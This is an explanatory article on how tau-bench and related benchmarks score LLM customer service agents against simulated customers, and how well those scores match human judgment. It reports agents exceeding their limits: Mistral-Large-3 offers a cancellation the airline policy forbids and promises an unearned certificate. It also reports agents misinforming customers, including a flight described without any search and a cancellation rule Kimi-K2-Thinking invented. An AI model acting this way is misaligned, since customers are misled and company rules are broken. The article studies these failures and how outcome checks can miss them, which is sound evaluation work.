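# Testing LLM customer service agents with simulated customers: how task success is scored and how well the scores match human judgment

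## What a simulated service test measures

Companies increasingly let language models deal with their customers, and these models can look up an order, issue a refund or cancel a flight. A simulated service test measures how well a model does this work before real customers depend on it. A second language model plays the customer and talks with the first, and a program or a third model grades the result. Researchers use such tests to compare models, and developers use them to decide which version of their own agent to release. Most of the evidence on how far the scores can be trusted comes from one family of benchmarks, which began with τ-bench ("tau-bench") in June 2024. The latest release is *𝜏³-Bench* from Sierra, a company that builds service agents itself.

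### A booking that the agent must not cancel

An airline task from τ-bench contains all the parts of a simulated service test. A customer named Sophia Taylor has a $128 one-way basic economy ticket from Charlotte to Phoenix and no travel insurance. She wants to cancel immediately because of a family emergency. The airline's rules, quoted in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), allow a cancellation only if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason. Taylor meets none of these conditions, so the agent has to refuse despite the family emergency.

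The service agent is the language model that answers the customer. It acts by calling tools, which are functions in the company's computer system, such as one that retrieves a reservation and another that cancels it. A call that changes the company's records, rather than only reading them, is a write. The policy is the written set of company rules that the agent must follow, and the agent can see it throughout the conversation. The cancellation tool works even when the policy forbids its use, so the agent has to decide not to use it.

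The simulated customer is another language model, with written instructions on who the customer is and what they want. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) uses GPT-4.1 as the customer and reproduces two conversations in which it plays a customer named Taylor. Taylor's instructions make her persistent. She refuses a transfer to a human employee. If she cannot cancel her flight, she asks to move it to May 22, and if that fails too, she tries to add insurance after the fact. An episode is one complete conversation on one task, including all its tool calls.

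The task writer also specifies the expected outcome, which consists of the correct final state of the records and any facts the customer must learn during the episode. For Taylor, the expected outcome is an unchanged reservation. A program called the outcome check compares the result of an episode with the expected outcome and returns pass or fail. According to *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), an episode in τ-bench passes if the final records match the one correct state and the agent's messages contain the required information. The other common grader is an LLM judge, a language model that reads the episode and scores it. Developers use LLM judges when they have no expected outcome to compare with, or when they care about something that comparing records cannot show, such as tone.

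### Why the customer has to answer back

Testing an agent on recorded conversations is simpler than simulating customers, but a sensible agent can lose points because its replies differ from the recording. The tester gives the agent a real dialogue up to some point and compares its next reply with the recorded one. For a long time this was the usual way to evaluate dialogue systems. *User Simulation with Large Language Models for Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Davidson, Romeo and colleagues, 2023) explains that the customer's lines are fixed, so they cannot adapt to a reasonable reply that nobody anticipated.

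Taylor's two conversations illustrate the difficulty. GPT-5, as the service agent, correctly refused her request and listed the four conditions, but then began to transfer her anyway, and she had to protest. She asked about May 22, asked about insurance, and finally picked "Option C" from a list of new flights. Mistral-Large-3 offered her a cancellation and a $100 travel certificate, and much of the rest of that conversation was about the offer. The task and the customer's instructions were identical, but the line in which she chooses Option C would make no sense in the Mistral conversation, because that agent had never listed any options. The records can also differ. Once an agent changes a record, every later lookup must return the changed version, and no recording made with a different agent can supply it.

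Trials with real customers are slow. Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006), in *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques*, noted that a statistically significant comparison of spoken dialogue systems usually takes a large number of people, which makes development expensive and each round of improvement long. Speed matters more now because developers of service agents so often change the model, the prompt, the policy and the tools. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, call a controlled human study for every candidate "prohibitively slow" and put the cost of a simulated and automatically judged conversation at a few cents. Their experiment covered 25 agent configurations and about 3,700 conversations. By comparison, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to take a single agent through 165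 tasks three times.

Live trials also expose people to the mistakes that the trial is meant to find. Cao and colleagues explain that an actual traveler in the Mistral conversation would have ended the chat believing that her reservation was cancelled and a certificate was coming, and learned otherwise at the airport. With a simulated customer, no traveler is harmed by such a mistake. The tester can also restore the records afterward and run the same case again, with the same agent or another one; Cao and colleagues ran every task four times. However, the result then depends on how well a language model imitates a customer.

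### Simulated users before 2024

Simulated users are older than language models. Some early researchers wrote them by hand as deterministic programs, which could not reproduce the variety of real behavior. The survey by Schatzmann and colleagues mostly covers the statistical simulators that came next, which used recorded dialogues to estimate how likely each kind of user response was after each kind of prompt from the system. In the simplest design, from 1997, the response depended only on the system's last question, so a simulated traveler flying from New York could also choose New York as the destination. Later designs gave the user a fixed goal, essentially a table of details such as cities and dates, and kept the answers consistent with it. Most of these simulators produced abstract intentions ("provide departure city") rather than sentences. They were mainly meant for training dialogue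 systems, which could learn by trial and error over far more simulated conversations than any recorded collection held.

By 2022 researchers were training language models on collections of dialogues to act as users, which required suitable dialogues for every new kind of service. Davidson and colleagues instead gave GPT-NeoX-20B two example dialogues and a goal, without further training, and had it converse with two existing systems for tasks such as booking restaurants and trains. They argued that a good simulated user should complete its goals at a rate close to that of people, who are often inefficient and hard to serve, whereas others had looked for a high completion rate. Their own simulator fell far short of the human rate. People reached their goals in 57% of conversations with one system and 72% with the other, while the simulated user reached its goals in 25% and 23%. It often failed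 because it ended the conversation before it had asked for everything.

τ-bench kept the prompted customer and changed what stands on the other side: an agent with tools, a policy that may oblige it to say no, and a set of records whose final state decides the score. Sierra has since added live voice calls, corrections to the older tasks, and a banking service in which the agent must search 698 internal documents for the rule that applies. The principle of scoring has carried over. In the banking tasks an episode succeeds if the right updates reach the simulated records, however persuasive or clumsy the conversation was.

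### Four meanings of success

That principle settles one question, but the rest of the Mistral conversation raises others. The agent correctly told Taylor that her ticket did not qualify for a refund. It then offered to cancel the reservation immediately anyway and to add the $100 certificate as a goodwill gesture to a Silver member. When she asked about May 22, it described a flight, HAT385, at 8:00 a.m. for $20 more, although it had not run a search. Taylor gave in, confirmed the cancellation and thanked the agent. Her message also contained the signal that ends a simulation, so the conversation stopped before the agent could call the cancellation tool. The episode passed because the reservation was still in place, which was the expected result.

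An outcome check can establish whether the agent left the records in the correct final state. This leaves little room for opinion if the task specifies that state correctly.

Whether the agent followed the rules is a separate question. Rules govern decisions and procedure as well as results: what the agent may offer, what it must verify, and when it must get the customer's consent before changing a record. Here the agent made two promises that don't appear in the records. It agreed to a cancellation that the policy forbids, and it promised a certificate that, as Cao and colleagues note, Silver members aren't entitled to.

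The agent also misinformed the customer, Taylor, who left with false beliefs about her reservation, a certificate and a flight. An agent can say false things even when its decision is correct, for example by rightly refusing a cancellation but giving the wrong reason. In another episode from the same experiments, the agent Kimi-K2-Thinking invented a 48-hour period of free cancellation. An outcome check catches false statements only when they concern a fact on the task's list, and Taylor's task lists no facts.

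The fourth and loosest sense is satisfaction. Taylor's thanks suggest that she was reasonably satisfied, though that would probably change at the airport. If the agent had handled everything correctly, she would have lost $128 during a family emergency and might well have given it a poor rating. Schatzmann and colleagues warned in 2006 that satisfaction with a dialogue system is hard to interpret because it can have many causes. The word "success" also doesn't always fit the customer's experience. Zhou and colleagues point out that a pass covers both completed requests and correct refusals, and a customer who is correctly refused gets nothing she asked for.

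An LLM judge can grade for any of the four, but only from the evidence it receives. Bodhwani and colleagues deliberately gave two judges different evidence. One took the role of an operations supervisor and received the whole transcript, including the tool calls and the customer's goal. The other took the role of a shopper and received only the conversation. In Taylor's case, a shopper judge could not detect that the reservation still existed.

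### Three kinds of human judgment

Researchers check automatic scores by comparing them with human judgments. But "agreement with humans" can mean different things, because the people in these studies had different roles and saw different information.

In an expert review, a trained person reads the entire episode, including its tool calls and record changes, and gives a verdict. Cao and colleagues examined by hand 131 airline episodes that had passed the outcome check but in which an LLM judge had found violations. Such a review takes time, but it can assess the records, whether the agent followed the rules, and whether what it said was true. For example, a reviewer has to look through the tool calls to see that the agent never searched for the flight it invented. An expert can only guess how the customer felt.

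A reader rating comes from someone who read the conversation but did not take part in it. Bodhwani and colleagues had a blind panel of three people rate 150 conversations for satisfaction, respect, clarity, perceived helpfulness and whether the customer would return, all of which are impressions of the service. Someone who read only the messages between Taylor and Mistral-Large-3 would see a courteous agent that seemed to have found a way to help, and would have little reason to give it a low rating. An LLM judge could therefore agree closely with a panel of readers and still approve an episode that an expert would reject.

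Participant ratings come from the person who played the customer. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, 451 people each received a role and a request, dealt with the agent, and then filled in a survey about the result and about qualities such as efficiency and the flow of the conversation. Participants know how much effort the exchange took, while someone reading the transcript has to infer it. However, they are still acting and have none of their own money at stake. The interface also showed them the agent's tool calls, which airline customers do not normally see.

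The survey offered five answers about the result, ranging from "No (task failed)" to "Fully (exceeded expectations)". One of them, "No (policy issue)", was for cases where the policy ruled out the request and the agent had explained this correctly. A participant in Taylor's position who met a flawless agent would choose that answer, while the outcome check would return a pass. Counting every "no" as a failure would then show a disagreement between the participant and the check, even though both results were accurate.

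People can also play the customer without judging whether the agent succeeded. Seshadri and colleagues had participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria carry out τ-bench's retail tasks, and scored the episodes with the benchmark's usual outcome check. This kind of comparison tests the simulated customer by measuring whether the agent passes as often with people as with the model that imitates them. It cannot show whether the check is right to pass an episode, because the same check scores both sets of episodes.

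## How the simulated customer and company are built and run

In a τ-bench episode, an ordinary program passes messages between the simulated customer and the service agent, stores the company's records and carries out the tool calls. Much of the design concerns what each of the two models is allowed to see.

### One retail episode from start to finish

In one of the retail tasks, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle from a delivered order and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The simulated customer gets these details from a short written instruction, which also includes her zip code and tells her to mention the return and the exchange together. If the shop can do only one, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. The instruction ends by describing her as in debt, sad today and very brief.

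The agent has only the retail policy, its tools and the messages Davis types, so it has none of this information. Davis receives the agent's messages, but not its tool calls or their results. Neither model has access to the database as a whole or to the expected outcome.

Davis opens the conversation with her request. The agent must first identify her, and can use a tool that finds an account by name and zip code. It then looks up the order and the available versions of the bed and the chair. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent cannot do both. Returning the bottle would get Davis $54.04 back, and the exchange would save her $41.64. A correct agent tells her both figures, and she picks the return. The agent then lists the details, asks for her explicit consent, and makes the only write call of the episode, which specifies the order, the bottle and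 her credit card. The expected outcome is that one return and the two amounts.

The company's tools are short Python functions, so the same call on the same records always returns the same answer and makes the same change. The functions also enforce some of the company's rules. For example, the exchange tool returns an error if the order has not been delivered. Other rules exist only in the policy. The airline's booking tool, for instance, requires the number of bags the customer must pay for, which the agent has to work out from the customer's membership level and cabin class.

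The simulated customer's messages vary between attempts at the same task. At each turn, the program adds the agent's latest message to the conversation and samples a reply from the customer model, which was GPT-4 in the first release. Sierra set the temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is, to 1 for the customer and 0 for the agent. Davis may therefore phrase her request differently each time, or ask for the amounts at a different point. This variation is deliberate, because real customers with the same problem do not all describe it in the same words. It also means that repeated attempts show how consistently an agent succeeds. Sierra measures this with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. GPT-4o, the best agent in the first release, solved 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but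 its pass^8 was below 25%.

The customer model can also end the episode by writing a fixed stop marker to signal that the matter is finished. The program then closes the conversation and runs the outcome check. Without the marker, the episode ends after 30 agent actions, counting both messages and tool calls. The timing of the marker can determine the result, as it did in Sophia Taylor's conversation with Mistral-Large-3.

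### Writing a task with only one correct result

People designed the database structure, tools and policies by hand, and kept them simpler than those of a real shop or airline. GPT-4 then wrote code that generated the records. The retail database holds 500 customers, 50 product types and 1,000 orders, and the airline database holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Finally, people wrote 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

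A task's author drafts the customer's instruction, has an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo attempt the task, and reads the conversation for points where the instruction left the customer free to choose. The author then specifies those choices and runs the task again. In Sierra's example, if the instruction does not say how the customer wants to pay, the simulated customer may choose a credit card in one run and a gift card in the next, so the final records differ although the agent did nothing wrong. Davis's preference for the larger saving serves the same purpose, because without it she could just as well choose the exchange. Sierra also ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected those that the agent rarely or never solved, since a task the agent never solves may be faulty rather than hard.

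The result has to be unique because the outcome check accepts only one final state. If the policy and the customer's wishes allowed two, an agent that reached the one the check doesn't accept would fail. With a single correct state, a program can score the result instead of human reviewers. Sierra describes this as accepting slow, careful writing in exchange for fast scoring. It also means the test leaves out ordinary cases in which several solutions would suit the customer equally well.

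The trial runs missed some errors in the customer instructions. Sierra examined 40 retail conversations in which GPT-4o had failed and traced 4 of the failures to a typo or an ambiguity in the customer's instruction. It fixed those, and later releases corrected more tasks. Sierra also acknowledges that tuning the instructions with one agent introduces some bias. For instance, it could easily have missed an ambiguity that matters only when an agent asks its questions in a different order.

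### A customer who has to press the buttons

Customers in the retail and airline tasks only talk to the agent. In technical support, the customer also has to look at the device and change its settings. τ²-bench, released in June 2025, adds telecom support tasks of this kind. The agent can read and change the company's accounts, and the simulated customer has 30 tools for operating a mock phone, 15 that read the phone's state and 15 that change it.

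In one of these tasks, John Smith's phone shows "No Service". Before the conversation begins, the program switches on airplane mode and dislodges the SIM card without telling the customer model. In an episode that Sierra reproduces, the agent asks Smith whether airplane mode is on and whether he has a signal. The customer model calls a tool that reads the phone's status, then replies that airplane mode is on and there are no signal bars. The tool also lists the SIM card as invalid, but the agent hasn't asked about it and Smith doesn't mention it. The agent sees only Smith's message. It has him turn off airplane mode, which doesn't help, and then asks about the SIM card. Smith checks it, reinserts it on the agent's advice and reports a full signal. The episode passes because the phone is now connected.

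Sierra generated these tasks with a program that combines small faults. Each fault comes with a function that creates it, one or more functions that repair it, and a test of whether the phone works. Fifteen groups of faults yield 2,285 tasks, and the benchmark uses 114 of them. For each task, the program confirms that the repairs solve the problem and that the problem persists until the last repair. The simulated customer's instructions can be shorter than in retail because the phone supplies many of the facts they would otherwise have to include.

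The tools also limit what the customer can get wrong. Sierra prompts the customer to call a tool only when the agent asks for that action, to perform one action at a time, and to base its answers on what the tool returns. For example, the program determines whether the phone has a signal, so the model does not have to make that up. A customer that used the tools to plan its own repairs could solve the problem without the agent, so Sierra has it react to requests instead.

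GPT-4.1 solved only 34% of the telecom tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. Sierra also ran the tasks without a customer, giving the agent the phone's tools as well as its own. GPT-4.1 scored about 18 percentage points lower with a customer than alone, and o4-mini about 25 points lower, so much of the difficulty lay in guiding someone else through the repair. Newer models have nearly solved these tasks. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* leaderboard with 99.3%. Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, from the same month, reports that leading models routinely pass more than 80% of the retail, airline and telecom tasks.

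### Searching a bank's documents

The older tasks give the agent the whole policy at the start. In the banking service, which Sierra released in March 2026 as *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), the agent has to search for it. The fictional bank has 698 documents, totaling about 195,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The 97 tasks require an average of 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls each. The agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51 appear only in the documents, so the agent can't use one until it has found the page that describes it. In one example, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the bank to freeze a card, but the rules for that type of card and the recent transactions require the agent to cancel it instead.

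The team had language models generate a structured list of the bank's products, with exact fees and rates, and then write the documents from that list. This order helps keep the tasks unambiguous because a task writer can check the list to confirm, for example, that only one savings account pays less than 3% interest, accepts early direct deposit and charges no overdraft fees. Two reviewers who had not written the tasks verified each expected final state and worked through at least one correct solution by hand.

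The simulated customer follows a general instruction and conditional rules. For example, if the agent asks about shipping, the customer requests the fast option. If the agent freezes all three debit cards, the customer reveals that one of them has turned up in a jacket pocket. The model improvises the rest of the conversation. The conditional rules let an author introduce a complication at the right moment. They also address a weakness that Shi and colleagues see in many simulated users, which inadvertently give the agent information about later parts of the conversation.

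When the benchmark was released, the best agent, GPT-5.2, solved 25.5% of the tasks on the first attempt. Searching was only part of the problem, because the best result was still only 39.7%, by Claude Opus 4.5, when Shi and colleagues gave the agents the documents they needed. By May 2026 GPT-5.5 had reached 37.4%, and Sierra put its pass^4 at 20.6%, compared with 9.3% for GPT-5.2. In the latest scores, from the independent tester Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* at the start of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. First and third place differ by less than one task out of 97, so the order of these three means little.

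### Answering a telephone call

τ-Voice, released in the same month, turns the retail, airline and telecom tasks into telephone calls. It keeps all 278 tasks with their tools and expected outcomes, which means that a voice agent's score is directly comparable with a text agent's. Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, describe how the caller works. GPT-4.1 writes what the customer says, and a speech synthesizer reads it aloud in one of seven voices with different accents. The program then mixes in sounds such as traffic or a barking dog, compresses the result to telephone quality and drops fragments of it, as a poor connection would. The caller also coughs and occasionally says "hold on" to someone else in the room.

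The program divides the call into 200-millisecond slices, which the caller and the agent exchange one at a time, so either can start talking while the other is still speaking. Every two seconds, one language model decides whether the caller should interrupt, and another decides whether the caller should murmur "mm-hmm". Simulated time stops while these models run, so the caller can use a slower and more capable model than a live call would allow. The caller reads a transcript of the agent's words instead of listening to them, so only the agent can mishear.

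Ray and colleagues tested voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI. With American accents, no background noise and no interruptions, the three solved between 31% and 51% of the tasks. Under realistic conditions they solved between 26% and 38%, whereas GPT-5 solved 85% of the same tasks by text. Many calls failed at the first step, when the agent misheard a name or an email address, even one spelled out letter by letter, and could not find the account. In the retail tasks, accents alone lowered the score by an average of 10 percentage points, ranging from 1 point for Google to 18 for xAI. Because the accents are synthetic, Ray and colleagues treat these differences as indicative only.

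Voice agents then improved quickly. Sierra's *τ-voice* reports a best score of 30% for a model from August 2025 and 67% for xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 in April 2026. BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads* reports 52.1% for the same model, from a run by Artificial Analysis on the same number of tasks. This 15-point difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst voice agents in the first realistic test, so voice scores from different testers should not be ranked together.

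Even a single leaderboard may test agents under different conditions. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* now uses τ-Voice 2.0, and it runs the GPT-Live-1 models with a caller that generates its speech in real time and with extra instructions for the agent. Newer voice models, including Grok Voice 3.0, have also appeared. According to *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google* (Riley, 2026), it led OpenAI and Google in October on an index of speech models, but that index is not a τ-Voice score.

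### When the simulated customer makes the mistake

The simulated customer can lower the agent's score by inventing facts, departing from its instructions or ending the conversation too early. In one retail task, Ivan Hernandez wants to cancel an air purifier. According to his instruction, he does not remember his email address, and he does not want to cancel anything if the refund cannot go to a gift card. If the customer model makes up an address, the agent will search for an account that does not exist. If the model accepts a refund by another method, it authorizes a cancellation that Hernandez was supposed to refuse. The general prompt for customers in τ²-bench prohibits both errors by requiring the model never to make up information, to treat anything the instruction omits as unknown, and to follow the instruction strictly.

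It is not always clear whether a simulated customer has made a mistake. In one of the first τ-bench conversations, the customer wanted to exchange a lamp for a less bright one and approved the agent's suggestion without checking its features. Sierra listed this as a weakness of the customer model, but also argued that agents have to cope with real customers, who differ in skill and knowledge.

To measure how often the simulated customer makes errors, Sierra had two people review each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the customer and the agent. The reviewers saw the customer's instruction and general rules, all messages and all tool calls. They judged whether each of the customer's turns followed the rules and the instruction, used the tools correctly and continued the conversation naturally. They called an error critical if it made the task impossible to complete, for example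 because the customer asked for something that contradicted its own goal. They called all other errors benign.

| Service | Conversations | With a critical error | With only benign errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13% | 34% | 47% |
| Retail | 50 | 12% | 28% | 40% |
| Telecom | 50 | 6% | 10% | 16% |

Sierra attributes the lower error rate in telecom to the simulated customer's tools, which tie its answers to the state of the phone. The overall difference is unlikely to be due to chance, with errors in 8 of 50 telecom conversations and 20 of 50 retail conversations. The evidence on critical errors is much weaker because they occurred in only 3 telecom conversations and 6 retail ones. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of the tools, because a telecom customer wants only a working phone, while a retail customer may have several requests with conditions attached.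 Sierra had not tried giving tools to the retail and airline customers.

These rates also depend on which models play the customer and the agent. If 6% of telecom conversations were impossible to complete, even a flawless agent could score at most 94%. Claude Opus 4.6 later scored 99.3%, so critical errors must have been rarer in those runs. One possible reason is that the customer makes fewer mistakes when the agent gives clearer directions.

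For voice calls, Ray and colleagues had two raters examine 91 failed calls and identify who made the first critical error. The raters agreed on 76 calls and settled the rest by discussion. Of the 91 calls, 43 came from tasks that text agents could solve but most voice agents failed even on a clear line. The simulated customer was at fault in 9 of these (21%). The other 48 came from tasks that most voice agents failed only under realistic conditions. The customer was at fault in 5 of these (10%), and in 4 of the 5 it had ended the call too early. These percentages are shares of failed calls on selected tasks, so they are not comparable with the rates in the table. They suggest that voice agents are somewhat better at such tasks than their scores indicate.

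The outcome check fails any run that ends in the wrong state, so it does not show whether the agent or the simulated customer caused the error. In τ²-bench, the customer model can end the conversation with an out-of-scope marker if its instruction does not contain enough information to continue. The marker automatically flags gaps in the instruction, but a model that invents the missing information is unlikely to use it. Repeated runs also help locate faulty tasks, because a very low success rate is a reason to check the task. Both Sierra and Ray and colleagues had people read the conversation alongside the customer's instruction to establish that the customer caused a particular failure.

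They mainly count errors that made the agent fail, but a customer's mistake can also help the agent. For example, Taylor's early stop marker kept Mistral-Large-3 from making the forbidden cancellation. If a reviewer regarded that as a customer error, it would be benign under Sierra's definition because it did not prevent the correct result. Reviewers who examine only failed episodes, as the τ-Voice raters did, would not see it.

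## How success is computed from the expected outcome

When an episode ends, the outcome check reduces it to one number: 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. In τ-bench this number, r, is the product of two smaller checks:

r = r_action × r_output

The factor r_action is 1 if the company's final records exactly match the correct final state, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain every fact on the task's list. A factor is 0 if its condition isn't met, and if either factor is 0, their product is 0. There is no partial credit, so an agent that correctly makes four of the five changes a customer asks for scores 0.

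### Three ways to serve Mei Davis

In Mei Davis's task, the program produces the correct final state by running one write call on the starting records. The call returns the water bottle for a refund to her credit card. The agent's messages must contain "54.04" for the return and "41.64" for the exchange. The formula scores three possible episodes as follows.

| What the agent does | r_action | r_output | r |
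|---|---|---|---|
| Tells Davis both amounts correctly, then returns the bottle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tells her only that the return is worth more, at $54.04, then returns the bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tells her both amounts but swaps them, so she picks the exchange and the agent makes it | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Lookups leave the records unchanged, so the agent can make them in any number and order without affecting its score. It can also word its messages as it likes, because the check only searches them for the two amounts.

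That search is crude. In the last row, it finds both amounts even though the agent has attached each to the wrong option. The episode fails only because Davis acts on the mistake and gets the wrong transaction. If she had wanted the return anyway and asked about the exchange out of curiosity, the agent could have given her the same false figures and passed. An agent that rounds the refund to "about $54" also fails, though few customers would object.

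Sierra notes that r = 1 may be necessary for success but not sufficient. In its example, the agent returns an item without getting the customer's explicit consent, which breaks the policy but leaves the same records as a proper return. An agent can also pass a task that calls for a refusal without refusing. If it greeted Sophia Taylor and then did nothing, it would pass, because her reservation would be unchanged and her task lists no facts. r = 1 is necessary only if the task's author specified the right outcome.

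### Comparing calls, final states or single conditions

A program can also compare the agent's tool calls with a list of correct ones, or test a few conditions that the final state must meet. τ²-bench supports both, and Sierra lets each task use its own selection of checks. The table below applies four checks to four more episodes with Davis. The agent states both amounts correctly in every episode, so the results depend only on its calls and the records.

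| Episode | Should it pass? | Same calls, same order | Expected calls present | Same final state | Condition: bottle marked for return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent looks up the chair before the bed, then returns the bottle | Yes | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Agent returns the bottle and also cancels an unrelated order | No | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Agent refunds a gift card, assuming the policy allows it and Davis agrees | Yes | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
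| Agent returns the bottle without asking for consent | No | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Requiring an agent to make the expected calls in the expected order rejects many good episodes, since any harmless deviation breaks the match. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) avoids such matching because different sequences of calls can serve the same customer equally well.

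The version in τ²-bench is looser and requires only that every expected call occurs somewhere in the episode. An agent can therefore pass after taking harmless extra steps, but also after taking a wrong action, such as cancelling the order in the table. An episode can pass even if someone undoes the repair. For example, airplane mode on the mock phone is a toggle, so a customer who presses it twice has made the expected call but still has no signal.

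Comparing the final state handles both problems, because an agent passes if it reaches the correct records by any route and fails if it makes any extra change. However, only one result counts as correct, which is the only reason the gift card refund fails.

An assertion, Sierra's term for a single condition, can accept several final states. The telecom tasks use only assertions, such as one that tests whether the phone's service status is "connected". Assertions suit repairs, where the customer mainly wants a working phone. They also suit tasks that a program assembles from small faults, because each fault has its own assertions and the program only has to combine them.

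An assertion checks only the conditions it specifies, so it can miss other changes the agent makes. For example, one of the telecom agent's tools switches on roaming. If the agent had used it on John Smith's line without asking, the episode would still have passed because his phone would still have been connected. A comparison of the complete records would have caught the change. A task author can add assertions against such side effects, but only if they anticipate them.

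None of the four checks detects the missing consent. τ²-bench also allows plain-language assertions about the conversation, for instance that the agent diagnosed the cause of the problem. One of these could require the customer's consent before a return. But a simple program cannot decide whether a customer consented, so the score would depend on an LLM judge that reads the conversation.

### The probability of succeeding every time

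Suppose an agent solves a task with probability ρ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The probability that all k attempts succeed is then ρ^k. Averaging this probability over all tasks gives pass^k. The tester doesn't know ρ and has only the results of n attempts at the task, c of which succeeded.

The simplest estimate of the chance that all k attempts succeed is the observed success rate c/n raised to the power k, which is too high on average, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. Observed rates vary around the true rate, and once they are raised to a power, those that are too high by chance increase the average more than those that are too low reduce it. The calculation in effect draws k attempts with replacement, so it can count the same success several times.

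Sierra's estimate uses each attempt at most once. It considers every possible group of k different attempts and computes the share of groups in which all of them succeeded. There are C(n,k) ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(c,k) of these contain only successes, so the estimate for the task is

C(c,k) / C(n,k)

Each group consists of k independent attempts, so the probability that all of them succeed is ρ^k. The share of groups in which every attempt succeeds therefore equals ρ^k on average.

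Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts at a task. The estimated chance that it succeeds in a single attempt (k = 1) is 6/8, or 0.75. To estimate the chance that it succeeds in all of four attempts (k = 4), we count the possible groups of four among the 8 attempts. Of the 70 groups, 15 contain only successes, so the estimate is 15/70, or 0.21. Raising 0.75 to the fourth power would have given 0.32. The estimate is sensitive to single failures. For k = 4, it is 0.50 with 7 successes in 8 attempts, 0.07 with 5, and 0 with 3 or fewer.

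Two agents that both succeed in 75% of their attempts can have very different pass^4 scores. An agent that succeeds in exactly 6 of 8 attempts on every task has a pass^4 of 0.21. An agent that always solves three quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^4 of 0.75, and its score stays at 0.75 as k increases. In practice, an agent with a true success rate of 75% on each task wouldn't get exactly 6 successes every time. It would get 8 on some tasks and 4 on others, and its pass^4 would average 0.32.

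A company would usually prefer the predictable agent. If the company can recognize the kinds of request that this agent always fails to handle, it can send them to an employee, whereas the erratic agent may fail any customer.

These agents can have the same average pass rate, so that rate alone is not enough to calculate pass^k, but it does set a lower limit. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that when repeated attempts share something that affects their chance of success, in this case the task, the probability that all k succeed is at least the average rate to the power k. The actual figure can be much higher. On the first retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, but it was close to 25%. GPT-4o must therefore have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely, so its results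 on a given task were fairly predictable.

A model can also succeed more consistently in one service than in another. In Sierra's τ²-bench results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved roughly half of the tasks in both telecom and airline on a single attempt. But its pass^k fell faster in telecom as k increased, so its telecom successes were less repeatable.

A low pass^k can mean that an agent is inconsistent or that it solves few tasks. An agent that solves the same 30% of tasks every time has a pass^4 of 0.30, slightly below the 0.32 expected of an agent with a 75% chance of solving each task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which uses an airline agent handling refund requests as its example, proposes a separate measure of consistency. The measure divides the variation in an agent's results by the largest variation possible at its accuracy, so an agent that solves few tasks can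 still count as consistent.

Coding benchmarks often report the opposite measure, pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For 6 successes in 8 attempts, pass@4 is 1, because any group of four must include a success. Pass@k suits code because a programmer can run tests and discard the failed versions, but a customer can't discard a conversation in which the agent wrongly cancelled their order.

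Training can also affect the two measures differently. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training on Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business tasks. Its average success on a single attempt rose by between 4 and 15 percentage points, depending on the type of business, but the two versions had almost the same pass@k at k = 20. Training apparently helped the model succeed more often on tasks it could already sometimes solve, rather than enabling it to solve many new ones.

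### How much of a score is chance

The airline service has only 50 tasks, so an agent's score on them can differ by chance from its true success rate on tasks of this kind. The usual measure of this error is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the success rate and N is the number of tasks. For an agent with a true success rate of 85%, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15/50), or about 5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors to each side, so scores from 75% to 95% would be unsurprising. With the 115 retail tasks, the interval still extends 6 to 7 points to each side.

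Even this calculation understates the uncertainty in small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of benchmark results with known true rates. With 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The method fails for an agent that passes all 50 tasks, because p(1 − p) is then zero and the interval has no width.

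Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which contains the true pass rates under which the observed result would be unsurprising. For 50 passes out of 50, the Wilson interval runs from 93% to 100%. For 43 out of 50, it runs from 74% to 93%, compared with 76% to 96% with the usual method.

Repeating the tasks reduces only part of the error. Milletarì and Kundu separate two sources of chance: which tasks happen to be in the benchmark, and how the agent happens to perform on each attempt. Further attempts average out luck within a task, but they do not add new tasks. With M tasks and n attempts at each, the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) is

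(variance between tasks + average variance within a task / n) / M

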